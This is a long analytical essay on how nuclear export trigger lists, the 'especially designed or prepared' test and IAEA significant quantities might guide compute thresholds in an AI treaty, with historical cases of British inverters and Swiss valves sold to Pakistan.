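# Nuclear trigger lists and IAEA significant quantities as models for defining controlled AI activity

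## How nuclear rules draw a line, and why an AI treaty needs one

A nuclear trigger list names goods, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, that a country may export only if international inspectors can check the nuclear material they use or produce. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses it to plan inspections. Both are part of a system that governments have built since the 1950s so that countries can run nuclear power stations without building weapons.

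Anyone drafting a treaty to limit the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar problem. Nearly all computing is harmless and the treaty has to leave it alone, so the text must define where controlled activity starts. Several proposals do this with an amount of computation. The nuclear lines have a record of about half a century, but they differ in kind, and which kind an AI treaty copies matters a good deal.

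### The material and the institutions

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different masses. It is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction because neutrons of any speed can split it, whereas only fast ones split uranium-238. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few percent. From 20 percent upward, the IAEA calls the material highly enriched uranium (HEU) and classes it as "direct use", meaning that it could go into a weapon without time in a reactor or further enrichment.

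Plutonium is the other route. It barely exists in nature, but it forms in uranium fuel inside a working reactor. Somebody then has to separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

Each route needs large, specialised plants, which is why the material is the bottleneck for a bomb. A state cannot build one without it, however good its engineers are. For planning, the IAEA assumes that a state already has every facility it needs and has finished all the non-nuclear parts. It estimates that the state would then need seven to ten days to turn plutonium or HEU metal into weapon components, or three to twelve months if it had to start from natural or low-enriched uranium. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make HEU, and ordinary uranium-fuelled reactors produce plutonium as they run, so governments that wanted nuclear power could not simply ban the technology.

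The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Its text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles. The five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other parties promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in permitted use. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

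The IAEA checks whether states comply with their safeguards agreements, but it has no police powers. If its board finds that a state has broken an agreement, the board reports the breach to the agency's members and the UN Security Council, and governments largely decide what happens next.

Two smaller groups of exporting countries deal with trade. The Zangger Committee began meeting in 1971 to agree on what the NPT's export clause covers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) followed in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device. The NSG describes itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). It keeps a trigger list close to the Zangger Committee's and, since 1992, a dual-use list of industrial goods that also have nuclear uses. Neither group's rules are binding under international law, but member governments apply them through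 their own export licensing.

### Two phrases that nobody had defined

Much of this system hangs on two short pieces of text. The first is Article III.2 of the NPT. Each party promises not to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material unless safeguards apply. The same goes for equipment, and for other materials, if they are "especially designed or prepared for the processing, use or production of special fissionable material". (Special fissionable material is plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The IAEA's founding Statute defines that term, and the NPT does not.)

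The second is the objective of safeguards. After the NPT took effect, the IAEA's members agreed on a model for the inspection agreements that the treaty required. The IAEA published it as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 28, inspectors aim for "timely detection" if a state diverts "significant quantities" of its peaceful nuclear material to weapons or to "purposes unknown", and the risk of being caught early should deter states from trying.

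The Zangger Committee's *History* says the committee came together partly because the treaty's phrase for the equipment it covers, "especially designed or prepared", "was not defined anywhere in the Treaty". INFCIRC/153 defines nineteen terms, but "significant quantities" and "timely" are not among them. The diplomats settled the principle, and others had to supply the content. An informal group of exporting governments did this for the equipment, and the IAEA's staff and advisers did it for the quantities.

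Because the NPT left the terms open, fifteen exporters who met in Vienna could agree on a list, and later lengthen it, without amending the treaty. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sits on the IAEA's board.

### Four ways to define a controlled activity

Nuclear rules pick out what they control in at least four ways.

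- By named item. The NSG's trigger list names nuclear reactors and reprocessing plants, along with equipment for them.
- By parameter, a measurable property with a value at which control begins. A machine tool falls under the NSG's dual-use list if it can position its cutting head more precisely than a stated distance.
- By quantity. Under INFCIRC/153 a state has to notify the IAEA before it exports more than one "effective kilogram" of safeguarded material, a unit that weights different materials so that they can be added together.
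- By intended use. In 2004 the NSG adopted a "catch-all" provision, so that governments can control nuclear-related goods on no list at all if the buyer may intend them for a weapons programme.

Named items, parameters, quantities and intended use put different burdens on the people who apply the rules. With a named item, a customs officer mostly has to recognise an object. Checking a parameter requires a measurement or a trustworthy data sheet. Quantities require bookkeeping, because ten small shipments can add up to one large one. INFCIRC/153 addresses this by counting shipments to the same country within three months together. Establishing intended use requires evidence about somebody's plans, which is usually the hardest to get and the easiest to dispute.

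In practice the four overlap. "Especially designed or prepared" applies to named equipment, but it also concerns the designer's purpose. HEU is a material defined by a parameter, at least 20 percent uranium-235, and inspectors count it by weight.

### A legal duty and a detection goal

Numbers in nuclear rules serve one of two purposes, which people often confuse. Some mark the point where a legal duty begins or ends. For example, a state must give notice of exports above one effective kilogram, but not of smaller ones. Similarly, paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153 lets a state ask for small holdings to be exempt from safeguards, provided that the exempt special fissionable material never exceeds one kilogram in total.

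The significant quantity, by contrast, sets the size of diversion that inspectors should be able to detect. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, but that does not mean a state may divert 7. Safeguards under the NPT cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, so a state that moved a much smaller amount into a weapons programme would still break its agreement. Similarly, a driver doing 52 where the limit is 50 is speeding, even if the speed camera flashes only at 55 to allow for instrument error.

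In an account of safeguards from the early 1980s, the IAEA wrote that its detection goals "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms", and that policy therefore had to play a part in choosing them. It described the goals as guidelines, not rigid requirements. The current table of significant quantities appears in the *Safeguards Glossary*, and the IAEA notes in the foreword that the glossary has no legal status.

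Because a detection goal depends on what inspectors can do, it can move from one building to the next. The early-1980s account has a good pair of examples. At a typical research reactor inspectors could count fuel assemblies one by one, so they aimed to notice a single missing assembly, with at most 400 grams of HEU in it. That is far below one significant quantity. At a few plants that processed low-enriched uranium as powder and gas, measurement errors came to around 1 percent of everything that passed through. One percent of a large plant is a lot of uranium, and there the inspectors had to accept a goal of up to five significant quantities. The states that ran these plants had no extra freedom to divert, and the IAEA was simply less sure of catching them at that stage. (It took some comfort from the fact that low-enriched uranium needs further processing before it is any use in a weapon,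 which gives inspectors a second chance.)

### Computing power as the thing to count

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers step by step, using a great deal of data, until the model performs well. Training consists mostly of simple arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, which differs from the total as litres per minute differs from litres.

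The work runs on AI chips, specialised processors that sit by the thousand in data centres. One widely used chip, Nvidia's H100, has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at the precision common in training. Multiplication gives the total:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent of peak performance perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. One thousand reach the same total in 1,000 days. A limit on total compute is therefore a different rule from a limit on the number of chips, even though total compute depends partly on the number of chips.

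The case for governing AI through compute comes in its best-known form from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anybody can copy the first two, and trained models too, at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them a practical point of control:

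- Large training runs are detectable, since they take thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.
- Chips are excludable, in that a supplier can refuse to hand them over.
- Compute is quantifiable, so a developer can report a figure and somebody else can check it.
- Only a few firms can carry out several of the key steps in making the chips.

The last of these is perhaps the closest match to the nuclear bottleneck. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

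Inspectors could in principle track something other than compute, such as electricity or algorithms. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) preferred compute because the alternatives have broader uses outside AI. They started from an IAEA framework and kept its basic division between checking what a state has declared and looking for what it has not. They covered only activity on the scale of thousands of AI chips over several months, partly because a lower line would be more intrusive, bringing in small computing clusters and even consumer hardware. Another reason was that, as in nuclear inspection, verification tends to rely on sampling and estimates, so small violations are hard to tell from statistical noise.

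The comparison with nuclear material has limits. Inspectors can weigh plutonium long after it is produced, but floating-point operations don't persist, so inspectors would have to reconstruct the total from chips, records and power readings. As Koopmanschap and Barten note, better algorithms also lower the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so a fixed threshold covers less and less of the dangerous activity over time. A FLOP count is also only a proxy for the risks people worry about. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors confirmed beyond doubt that a model used fewer than X operations, someone would still have to show that X was the right limit.

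### What a compute trigger would copy

A compute trigger is an amount of computation, or of computing hardware, at which a duty or a prohibition begins. Each of the four nuclear methods has a possible counterpart in an AI treaty. The treaty could name particular chips, or it could set a parameter, such as speed, and cover any chip above a certain value regardless of its name. It could set a quantity, either of FLOP in a training run or of chips under one owner's control. Or it could apply based on what the developer intends to build.

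Koopmanschap and Barten describe a compute threshold as an amount above which a violation becomes possible, and they add that inspectors must verify all compute above it. One number then sets both where the rules start to apply and how small a cluster of chips inspectors must be able to find. The nuclear system kept these separate, and their own results suggest why an AI treaty might have to. One of the draft treaties they compare would start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Yet they find that an undeclared data centre is mostly detectable only down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 600 times as many, even if its owner makes no effort to hide it. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may well do better, but the gap is so wide that a fair amount of error wouldn't close it.

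To assess any compute trigger, we need to know which of the four ways of defining it uses and whether its number is a legal trigger or a detection goal. The second distinction matters for a developer just below the line, who has no obligations if the number is a legal trigger but may already be in breach if it is a detection goal, even though inspectors can't guarantee that they would detect the breach.

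## The Zangger Committee and Nuclear Suppliers Group trigger lists

Fifteen governments took about three years to agree on the first trigger list and get it published, though it had only twelve entries. Their delegates met in Vienna from 1971, with Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, as chair. Some of the states had joined the NPT and the rest expected to. According to the Zangger Committee, they wanted a shared definition of the equipment that Article III.2 covers, and shared terms for selling it "on a basis of fair commercial competition".

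Competition made it hard for exporters to require inspections. A buyer outside the NPT had no duty to accept them, so an exporter that insisted could lose a reactor order to a rival that didn't. With a common list, every seller would require inspections for the same goods.

By 1972 the delegates had agreed on two memoranda. Memorandum A covers nuclear material, and Memorandum B covers equipment and the non-nuclear materials that reactors need. The group had also decided to stay informal. According to the committee's history of its first two decades, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), the rules took effect without a binding agreement. Members instead exchanged notes in which each declared that it would apply the memoranda through its own export law. All but three also sent near-identical letters to the head of the IAEA and asked him to circulate them, which he did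 on 3 September 1974 as INFCIRC/209. Each April the members send one another confidential reports on what they have exported, or licensed for export, to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

The informal arrangement let governments adopt the list without presenting it as a duty under the NPT, which West Germany and the Netherlands could hardly have done because they had not yet ratified the treaty. Their letters, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), omit the other governments' reference to Article III.2, but the attached memoranda are the same. Every government also kept "discretion as to interpretation and implementation" and the right to require safeguards on unlisted goods. The United States pointed out this right in its letter because it already required safeguards on some unlisted items. However, this flexibility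 also meant that no government could hold another to the list.

### What the exporters argued about

An online archive on non-proliferation has posted summaries of British Foreign Office files from the 1970s, and they give a partial view of the bargaining. Britain worked to keep the list as short as possible, according to *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991*. It favoured complete reactors, and components that were easy to identify and essential to running one. The committee left out primary coolant pumps, which push coolant through the reactor core, and the shielded casks that carry spent fuel. (The pump exclusion can't have been total, since the 1974 text does list pumps for liquid metal. Those serve an unusual type of reactor and probably had few other buyers.)

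Zirconium was a harder case because it has both nuclear and other industrial uses. Reactor builders use it for the tubes around nuclear fuel because it absorbs few neutrons. *Pages 53-55 from FCO 551200* (2023) records that Britain opposed listing it because nuclear and non-nuclear uses were difficult to tell apart. The United States had decided not to supply nuclear-grade zirconium to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards. The question had come up over a reactor at Madras in India, and British officials wanted to know whether British companies had sold parts for it.

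The published entry looks like a compromise. It covers zirconium only as tubes especially designed or prepared for a reactor, in quantities above 500 kilograms, and with less than one part hafnium to 500 parts zirconium. Hafnium occurs naturally with zirconium, and reactor builders need it removed because it absorbs neutrons strongly. A licensing officer can measure the hafnium content. The entry combines all four methods that nuclear rules use.

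The Soviet Union was a major exporter but not one of the fifteen, and getting its support took up part of the time between the 1972 agreement and publication. When the committee met on 12 February 1973, it still had no official Soviet reaction, and the delegates were also discussing how to define graphite for nuclear use, according to *Pages 13-17 from FCO 551200* (2023). (The archive's summary dates this meeting to 1975, but the file is from 1973 and the list was already public by 1975.) Two weeks later, American and Soviet officials held a separate meeting. The Soviet side brought its own list of items it thought needed safeguards and proposed additions to the committee's list, according to *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023). *Pages 11-12 from FCO 551200* (2023) reports that the Americans replied that the existing list was a compromise and drew attention to France's position.

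Britain feared a long list that would catch ordinary trade, while the Soviet Union seems to have worried more about gaps. France, which was outside both the NPT and the committee, objected to any export policy that depended on NPT membership because it considered the treaty discriminatory. The Soviet Union did accept the result, and its letter is among the ten that the IAEA received on 22 August 1974.

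The conflict is easy to exaggerate. A few years later I.T. Manley, who ran the atomic energy division of Britain's Department of Energy, reviewed the old papers and reported that the committee had discussed a small number of items with broad agreement and excluded only two, according to *Pages 20-21 from FCO 96991* (2023). Manley's government had wanted a short list, so he may have been inclined to see agreement. Agreement was also probably easier because the committee, as he noted, had never discussed the hardest cases, the "grey area" goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses that were troubling officials by the time he wrote.

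### India's test and a second list

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, three months before the letters went to the IAEA. It had used technology from Canada and the United States. One of the first big transfers was a Canadian research reactor that came without safeguards, partly because Canada and India had agreed the deal before the IAEA existed.

American officials did not think the Zangger Committee was the place to respond. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025) reports from British archives that the US official Charles Van Doren told the British that the committee's explicit link to the NPT had made its approach unacceptable to France. Van Doren thought in hindsight that it might have been wiser to draft the list in broader terms. The United States therefore invited France, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and West Germany to secret talks in London in 1975, which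 became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The new group finished its guidelines that November and appended a two-page trigger list based on the Zangger Committee's. Springsteen (1975) reported the result to the White House in *Memorandum from George S. Springsteen, Executive Secretary, to National Security Adviser*. Fifteen governments, this time including France, published the guidelines through the IAEA in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254.

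The two equipment lists have stayed similar, and the groups differ mainly in what else the NSG controls and what it requires of buyers. The NSG also controls technology, meaning the know-how and software that go with the listed items. The Zangger Committee has no dual-use list like the NSG's because it can't go beyond what Article III.2 covers.

The Zangger Committee (2026) sets three conditions of supply for non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. The buyer must promise not to divert the nuclear material to explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on it, and not re-export the goods to another such state unless that state also accepts safeguards. The NSG adopted similar conditions and added physical protection against theft and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. At France's request, its guidelines applied to buyers both inside and outside the NPT.

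The biggest difference came in 1992, when the NSG adopted "full-scope" safeguards, which apply to all the nuclear activities in the buyer's country, as a condition of supply. Under the Zangger conditions, a state outside the NPT could place one imported reactor under safeguards and run an uninspected plant next door. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted full-scope safeguards, but France refused throughout the 1970s, and the NSG then held no full meeting between 1977 and 1991. It adopted the condition only after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme and France had decided to join the NPT. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) still exempt contracts from before 3 April 1992, as well as exports that are essential for the safe operation of an existing facility, provided that the facility is under safeguards.

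According to Stewart, the suppliers agreed on the list quickly in the 1970s and argued almost entirely about what duty it should trigger. This suggests that negotiators of an AI treaty could define controlled chips or training runs fairly early and still face the larger dispute over what developers above the threshold have to do.

The link to the NPT also had advantages. In 1981 Britain took a proposal for common controls on enrichment centrifuge parts to the Zangger Committee. It argued that developing countries would find it harder to attack the committee as a club of nuclear haves, because the committee had the wider membership and drew its authority from the treaty.

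Keeping the two lists consistent took some work. The Zangger Committee kept revising its list in the 1980s while the NSG was dormant, and British officials later asked whether the NSG should catch up, according to *Pages 120-132 from FCO 177-95* (2023). *Pages 79-80 from FCO 177-96* summarises a meeting in Vienna to align the texts, where the United States suggested that the Zangger list might eventually become a subset of the NSG's.

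### An entry and its clarification

Both trigger lists pair a short list of categories with an annex of "clarifications" that describes each category in more detail.

The 1974 entry for reprocessing is a single line covering plants for reprocessing irradiated fuel "and equipment especially designed or prepared therefor". The annex defines such a plant as including the equipment that normally touches and directly controls the spent fuel and the main process streams. A sale of the whole set of major items within that definition triggers safeguards. The committee thought that only two individual items qualified "in the present state of technology": remotely operated machines for chopping up spent fuel, and tanks for dissolving it whose shape prevents an accidental chain reaction. A government could also choose to apply the rules to other equipment within the definition.

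Some of the clarifications depended on how the industry did business at the time. The 1974 drafters did not list a reactor's internal structures, such as the plates that support the core. They reasoned that the supplier would normally provide these parts, since it had to guarantee that the whole reactor worked, and that separate sales were unlikely. The current Zangger list, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), includes them. It also covers coolant pumps generally, including those for ordinary water-cooled reactors, so one of Britain's two exclusions no longer applies.

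In its own account, which the IAEA circulates, the NSG calls its trigger list "illustrative", so an unlisted item can still qualify if it was especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. The NSG's dual-use list, by contrast, is definitive, and its entries are narrow.

### The entries with numbers

A few entries in the Zangger list apply only above a stated amount. The 1974 drafters justified all the cut-offs in Memorandum B by saying only that smaller quantities were "insignificant for practical purposes". They published no calculations for the figures.

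| Item | 1974 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Exempt if designed to make no more than 100 g of plutonium a year | No exemption |
| Heavy water for reactors, by weight of deuterium | Over 200 kg per recipient country in any 12 months | Over 200 kg per recipient country in a calendar year |
| Nuclear-grade graphite | Over 30 tonnes per recipient country in any 12 months | Over 1 kg, for reactor use only |
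| Zirconium tubes for reactors | Over 500 kg | Over 10 kg |
| Natural uranium | 500 kg or more per recipient country within 12 months | 500 kg or more per recipient country in a calendar year |

The reactor exemption was for "zero energy" reactors, which run at almost no power and are mainly useful for experiments. A reactor making 100 grams of plutonium a year would need 80 years to produce the 8 kilograms in one significant quantity. The drafters did not rely on this 100-gram limit alone. They also excluded from the exemption any reactor that somebody could reasonably modify to make significantly more, and any reactor built for sustained operation at significant power, whatever its plutonium output. Applying these exclusions requires judging what an owner could do with the reactor later, which is much harder than reading a design figure. The current list avoids this problem by covering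 every reactor that can sustain a controlled chain reaction.

Heavy water and graphite are on the list because each slows neutrons well enough for a reactor to run on natural uranium. A country with either one can make plutonium without first enriching uranium. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The list's figure of 200 kilograms of deuterium, which corresponds to about one tonne of heavy water, has not changed in half a century.

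The quantity threshold for graphite fell by a factor of 30,000. The 1974 entry covered any sufficiently pure and dense graphite in quantities above 30 tonnes, regardless of its intended use. The current entry keeps the same purity and density requirements but starts at one kilogram and covers only graphite for use in a reactor. Without the reactor-use condition, the lower threshold would have covered a lot of ordinary industrial trade. However, licensing officers now have to establish what the graphite is for, and they may have to rely mostly on the exporter's word. British exporters may need a licence anyway. *Export of nuclear equipment material and technology trigger list requirements*, the UK government's guidance, states that some nuclear-related items always need one, even where the amount or use keeps them off the trigger list.

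### Adding up shipments

A quantity limit that applied to each shipment separately would be easy to evade. Suppose a country wants 600 kilograms of deuterium and orders 50 kilograms a month. Each order is well below the 200-kilogram limit. Under the 1974 rule, the exporting government adds up all the deuterium it has sent that country over twelve months, so the fifth order brings the total to 250 kilograms and triggers safeguards.

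The older wording, "any period of 12 months", means a moving window that reaches back a year from each new delivery. The current list counts from 1 January to 31 December. This is presumably simpler to administer, but it loosens the limit. A buyer could now take 190 kilograms in December and another 190 in January without exceeding the limit in either year. Under the older wording, the January delivery would have exceeded it.

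A buyer could also spread its orders across several exporting countries. Each government applies the memoranda to its own exports, and neither version requires governments to add up one another's shipments. The confidential annual returns might reveal a pattern, but only after the goods have left. A treaty limiting how many AI chips a buyer could import would likewise need to specify the counting period and whether exporters must pool their figures.

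Neither the 1974 list nor the 2025 list sets a period over which zirconium exports are counted, so buyers could avoid the 1974 threshold of 500 kilograms by splitting their orders. They have much less to gain from splitting at today's threshold of 10 kilograms, or at the one-kilogram threshold for graphite, for which the committee dropped the annual count.

Sellers can also split equipment by selling a listed machine as a set of unlisted parts, which a weight limit cannot prevent. In a 1990s NSG text hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, governments adopted the general principle that transfers of component parts should not defeat the controls. They had not agreed on what counted as a component part, and promised to "continue to seek a workable definition".

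## The "especially designed or prepared" test

Most equipment entries on the trigger lists cover an object only if it is "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) for a nuclear purpose. Chemical companies routinely buy corrosion-proof tanks, but only a tank that meets this condition triggers safeguards. The entry for uranium enrichment at first contained little besides the condition. The 1974 list covered equipment "especially designed or prepared for the separation of isotopes of uranium". The clarification in the IAEA's circular repeated the phrase without defining it, adding only that the equipment included the "major items" especially designed or prepared for the separation process.

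### Three readings of the phrase

A licensing officer can read "especially designed or prepared" in at least three ways. The officer can ask what the designer intended, or can examine the object, whatever the intent, for features that only a nuclear use would explain. The officer can also stress "or prepared" and include an ordinary product that a manufacturer has adapted or made to order for a nuclear customer.

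Whether an item meets the test can depend on which reading is used. Enrichment plants need power supplies for their motors, as well as pumps and valves that resist uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas that the plants process.

| Item | Designer's intention | Features only a nuclear use explains | Preparation for a nuclear customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue vacuum pump, relined to resist the gas | Not EDP, since the maker designed it for general industry | Depends on whether other industries buy the same lining | EDP |
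| Valve made to order for an enrichment plant | EDP if the maker knew what it was for | Doubtful if other vacuum systems use similar valves | EDP |
| Power supply built to the buyer's specification | Not EDP if the maker started from a general design | Doubtful if other fast motors need the same output | EDP if building to a specification counts as preparing |

Only the preparation reading is likely to cover all three, but nobody can apply it by looking at the goods, because it depends on who the customer is. That makes it similar to the end-use rules that governments later wrote for unlisted goods. Drawings and sales literature can, however, provide evidence of the designer's intention. US rules on AI chips later used similar evidence by covering chips "designed or marketed" for data centres.

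A little evidence suggests that drafters thought "prepared" added something to "designed". The consolidated Zangger list, in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990), covers powders "especially prepared" for making a filter used in enrichment, and vacuum pumps "especially designed" for work with uranium hexafluoride. The choice of words looks deliberate in these entries, but most entries use the full phrase without distinguishing "designed" from "prepared".

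Each exporting government decides which reading to apply. The NSG's account of itself, which the IAEA circulated in 2026, notes that Article III.2 addresses "each State Party" and that the group does not decide collectively on licence applications. The account says a guiding question for adding an item to the trigger list is whether it meets "the EDP criteria", but does not set out those criteria.

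An exporter with a doubtful order can check the specification, the materials, the named user and whether anyone else buys the same product. The quantity ordered may also help. According to the 1990 list, some centrifuge parts are not difficult to make and contain no unusual materials, but a plant needs so many of them that "quantities can provide an important indication of end use". An exporter usually lacks a government's intelligence about the buyer.

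### British inverters

An inverter, also called a frequency changer, controls the speed of an electric motor by supplying alternating current at an adjustable frequency. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, need inverters, and so do some ordinary industrial machines.

In 1976 British officials learnt that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters from the British arm of Emerson Electric, an American company, for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. They had reason to suspect that the inverters were really for an enrichment plant. But the government did not try to prevent the sale. There "appeared to be no way" to do so under British law, according to a British note that Locke forwarded within the US State Department (*UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, 1978).

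Two years later Pakistan asked Emerson for more inverters. The specification had changed slightly, and technical experts in London were now more inclined to think the inverters were for a centrifuge plant. The British asked Washington whether the NSG's trigger list covered them. Locke agreed that they might fall within "the spirit if not the letter" of the list, if the British were right about the end use. The United States had no information of its own that Pakistan was working on centrifuges.

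The trigger list in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), published that February, gave seven examples of major enrichment equipment. They included "gas centrifuge assemblies" but no power supplies. The examples followed the words "such items include", so a government could have argued that the list was open and covered a purpose-built inverter. The government would then have had to call an inverter a major item and show that somebody had designed or prepared it for enrichment.

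The evidence for that was mixed. The inverters themselves looked industrial, and the suspicion came mostly from the order. A press report, summarised in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), described a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters, with specifications whose wording suggested a nuclear use. But the patented features of Emerson's design were not specific to centrifuges, according to a paper in the Foreign Office file summarised in *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023). Pakistan also had similar inverters from the earlier contract, and engineers trained to maintain them. The paper suggested that Pakistan knew enough to have an ordinary electronics manufacturer make copies.

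In public, the government relied on existing law. In July 1978 Frank Allaun, a Labour MP, asked the trade secretary, Edmund Dell, whether he had approved the supply (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 July 1978 vol 954 c787W*, 1978). Dell said no, and explained that Emerson would have needed a licence only if the goods had been on Britain's export control order. The order apparently did not yet match the NSG list even on centrifuges themselves, since *Pages 171-180 from FCO 372113* (2023) records an agreement to amend it.

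The suppliers knew about the gap. According to a British telegram summarised in *Pages 41-42 from FCO 37/2114* (2023), they had recognised since 1975 that standard industrial and scientific goods could also be used in nuclear plants, and had left them off the list partly because of their ordinary uses.

*Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023) records that ministers eventually decided to bring inverters under licensing and to refuse the licence for Pakistan. From 9 November 1978, anyone exporting a frequency changer with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz needed a licence, whatever the destination. That description, from a minister's answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979), contains no test of design or preparation, so an official could apply it from a data sheet. Officials could also tell Pakistan about a general control on frequency changers without voicing their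 specific suspicions.

Some of the equipment was shipped before the control took effect. One consignment left Tilbury in August 1978. In a letter summarised in *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023), the government described it as a common power supply for industrial and commercial use, unrelated to the disputed contract. Allaun told Parliament in July 1979 that the consignment had proved relevant to Pakistan's weapons programme and that a third of the total order had gone before the ban. Cecil Parkinson, a minister in the new government, replied to the first point that he could not account for a decision by the previous administration, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979).

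### Other suppliers

A British ban would achieve little if Pakistan could buy inverters elsewhere. *Pages 25-31 from FCO 372113* (2023) shows that officials worried about this for commercial as well as non-proliferation reasons. Britain therefore told other suppliers about the gap in the trigger list and asked them to take parallel steps, according to a summary of the State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978).

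*Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114* (2023) reports that the replies were mostly encouraging, but that Japan could not then control inverter exports. The National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011) includes two responses to a parallel American approach. Sweden worried about how to control goods that were not on the list. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already made significant purchases of dual-use technology there.

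The Foreign Office had recognised that Pakistan already had the technology to make inverters, and that delay might be the best achievable outcome, according to *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023). It is hard to tell how much the campaign delayed Pakistan. In December 1978 the CIA warned that Pakistan might still acquire the main missing components for a significant enrichment capability. By August 1981 the United States had made some 300 diplomatic approaches to stop nuclear-related sales to Pakistan. Richard Williamson, an official at the US arms control agency, judged the effort "relatively successful", especially on enrichment. His agency had helped to prepare the approaches, so he was not a disinterested judge, but the report cited particular equipment that they had stopped.

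The British control changed how Emerson behaved. In 1980 the company told the Department of Energy about another possible Pakistani order before accepting it, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). Emerson had lost money on the earlier contract and was willing to supply the goods. The department agreed to assess the technical details and the likely end use.

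### Swiss valves

Switzerland ran into the same problem in 1979 over VAT, a Swiss valve maker. The Swiss regulations specifying the trigger list covered centrifuge assemblies but not parts. Von Arx, an official in the Swiss foreign ministry, told British diplomats that the government therefore had no legal basis to stop VAT from making valves and selling them to Pakistan. It could only try to dissuade the company, according to a British telegram summarised in *Page 18 from FCO 96949* (2023).

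The same was true of selling know-how. Switzerland had warned the IAEA in January 1978 that it lacked the laws to fully apply the NSG's principles on technology transfer, and Belgium and Japan had sent similar letters.

Von Arx also complained that when the suppliers drew up the list, Britain and the United States were among those that did not accept Switzerland's suggestion to name each specific component. He said Switzerland could have prevented the sale with the longer list. Even if the suppliers now agreed to lengthen it, the Swiss would need many months to amend their regulations. As a Swiss official, von Arx had an obvious reason to blame the list, but his complaint is consistent with Britain's preference for a short list of readily identifiable items.

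The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives a harsher account, in which the Swiss government approved VAT's sale on the ground that the ban covered only complete centrifuges. The telegram instead suggests that the government lacked the power to refuse. Even so, Switzerland could have changed its regulations sooner and was free to read its NPT obligation more broadly than the list.

A second Swiss company, CORA Engineering, is a better test of the phrase itself. It had delivered a complete installation for feeding uranium hexafluoride into Pakistan's enrichment plant, according to the State Department's *Paper on Activities by Swiss Firms* (1980). The Americans told the Swiss that CORA was supplying equipment "specially designed and prepared" for the plant, almost the words of Article III.2. A custom-built feed system for an enrichment plant would seem to qualify under any of the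 three readings. Yet it was not a centrifuge assembly, so an official who treated the published examples as the whole list could let it through. (The American paper was an attempt to persuade the Swiss, and no court or committee ruled on the question.)

Swiss officials said in October 1979 that they were taking steps to prohibit Swiss companies from supplying Pakistan's nuclear programmes. VAT said it had delivered its last "specially made" valves in September 1979. The State Department nevertheless believed that CORA, and possibly VAT or people associated with it, had supplied valves as late as May 1980. Swissinfo's *Swiss block sale over concern about Pakistani nuclear programme* reports that Switzerland has since blocked a sale because of how the goods might be used.

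### The list grows

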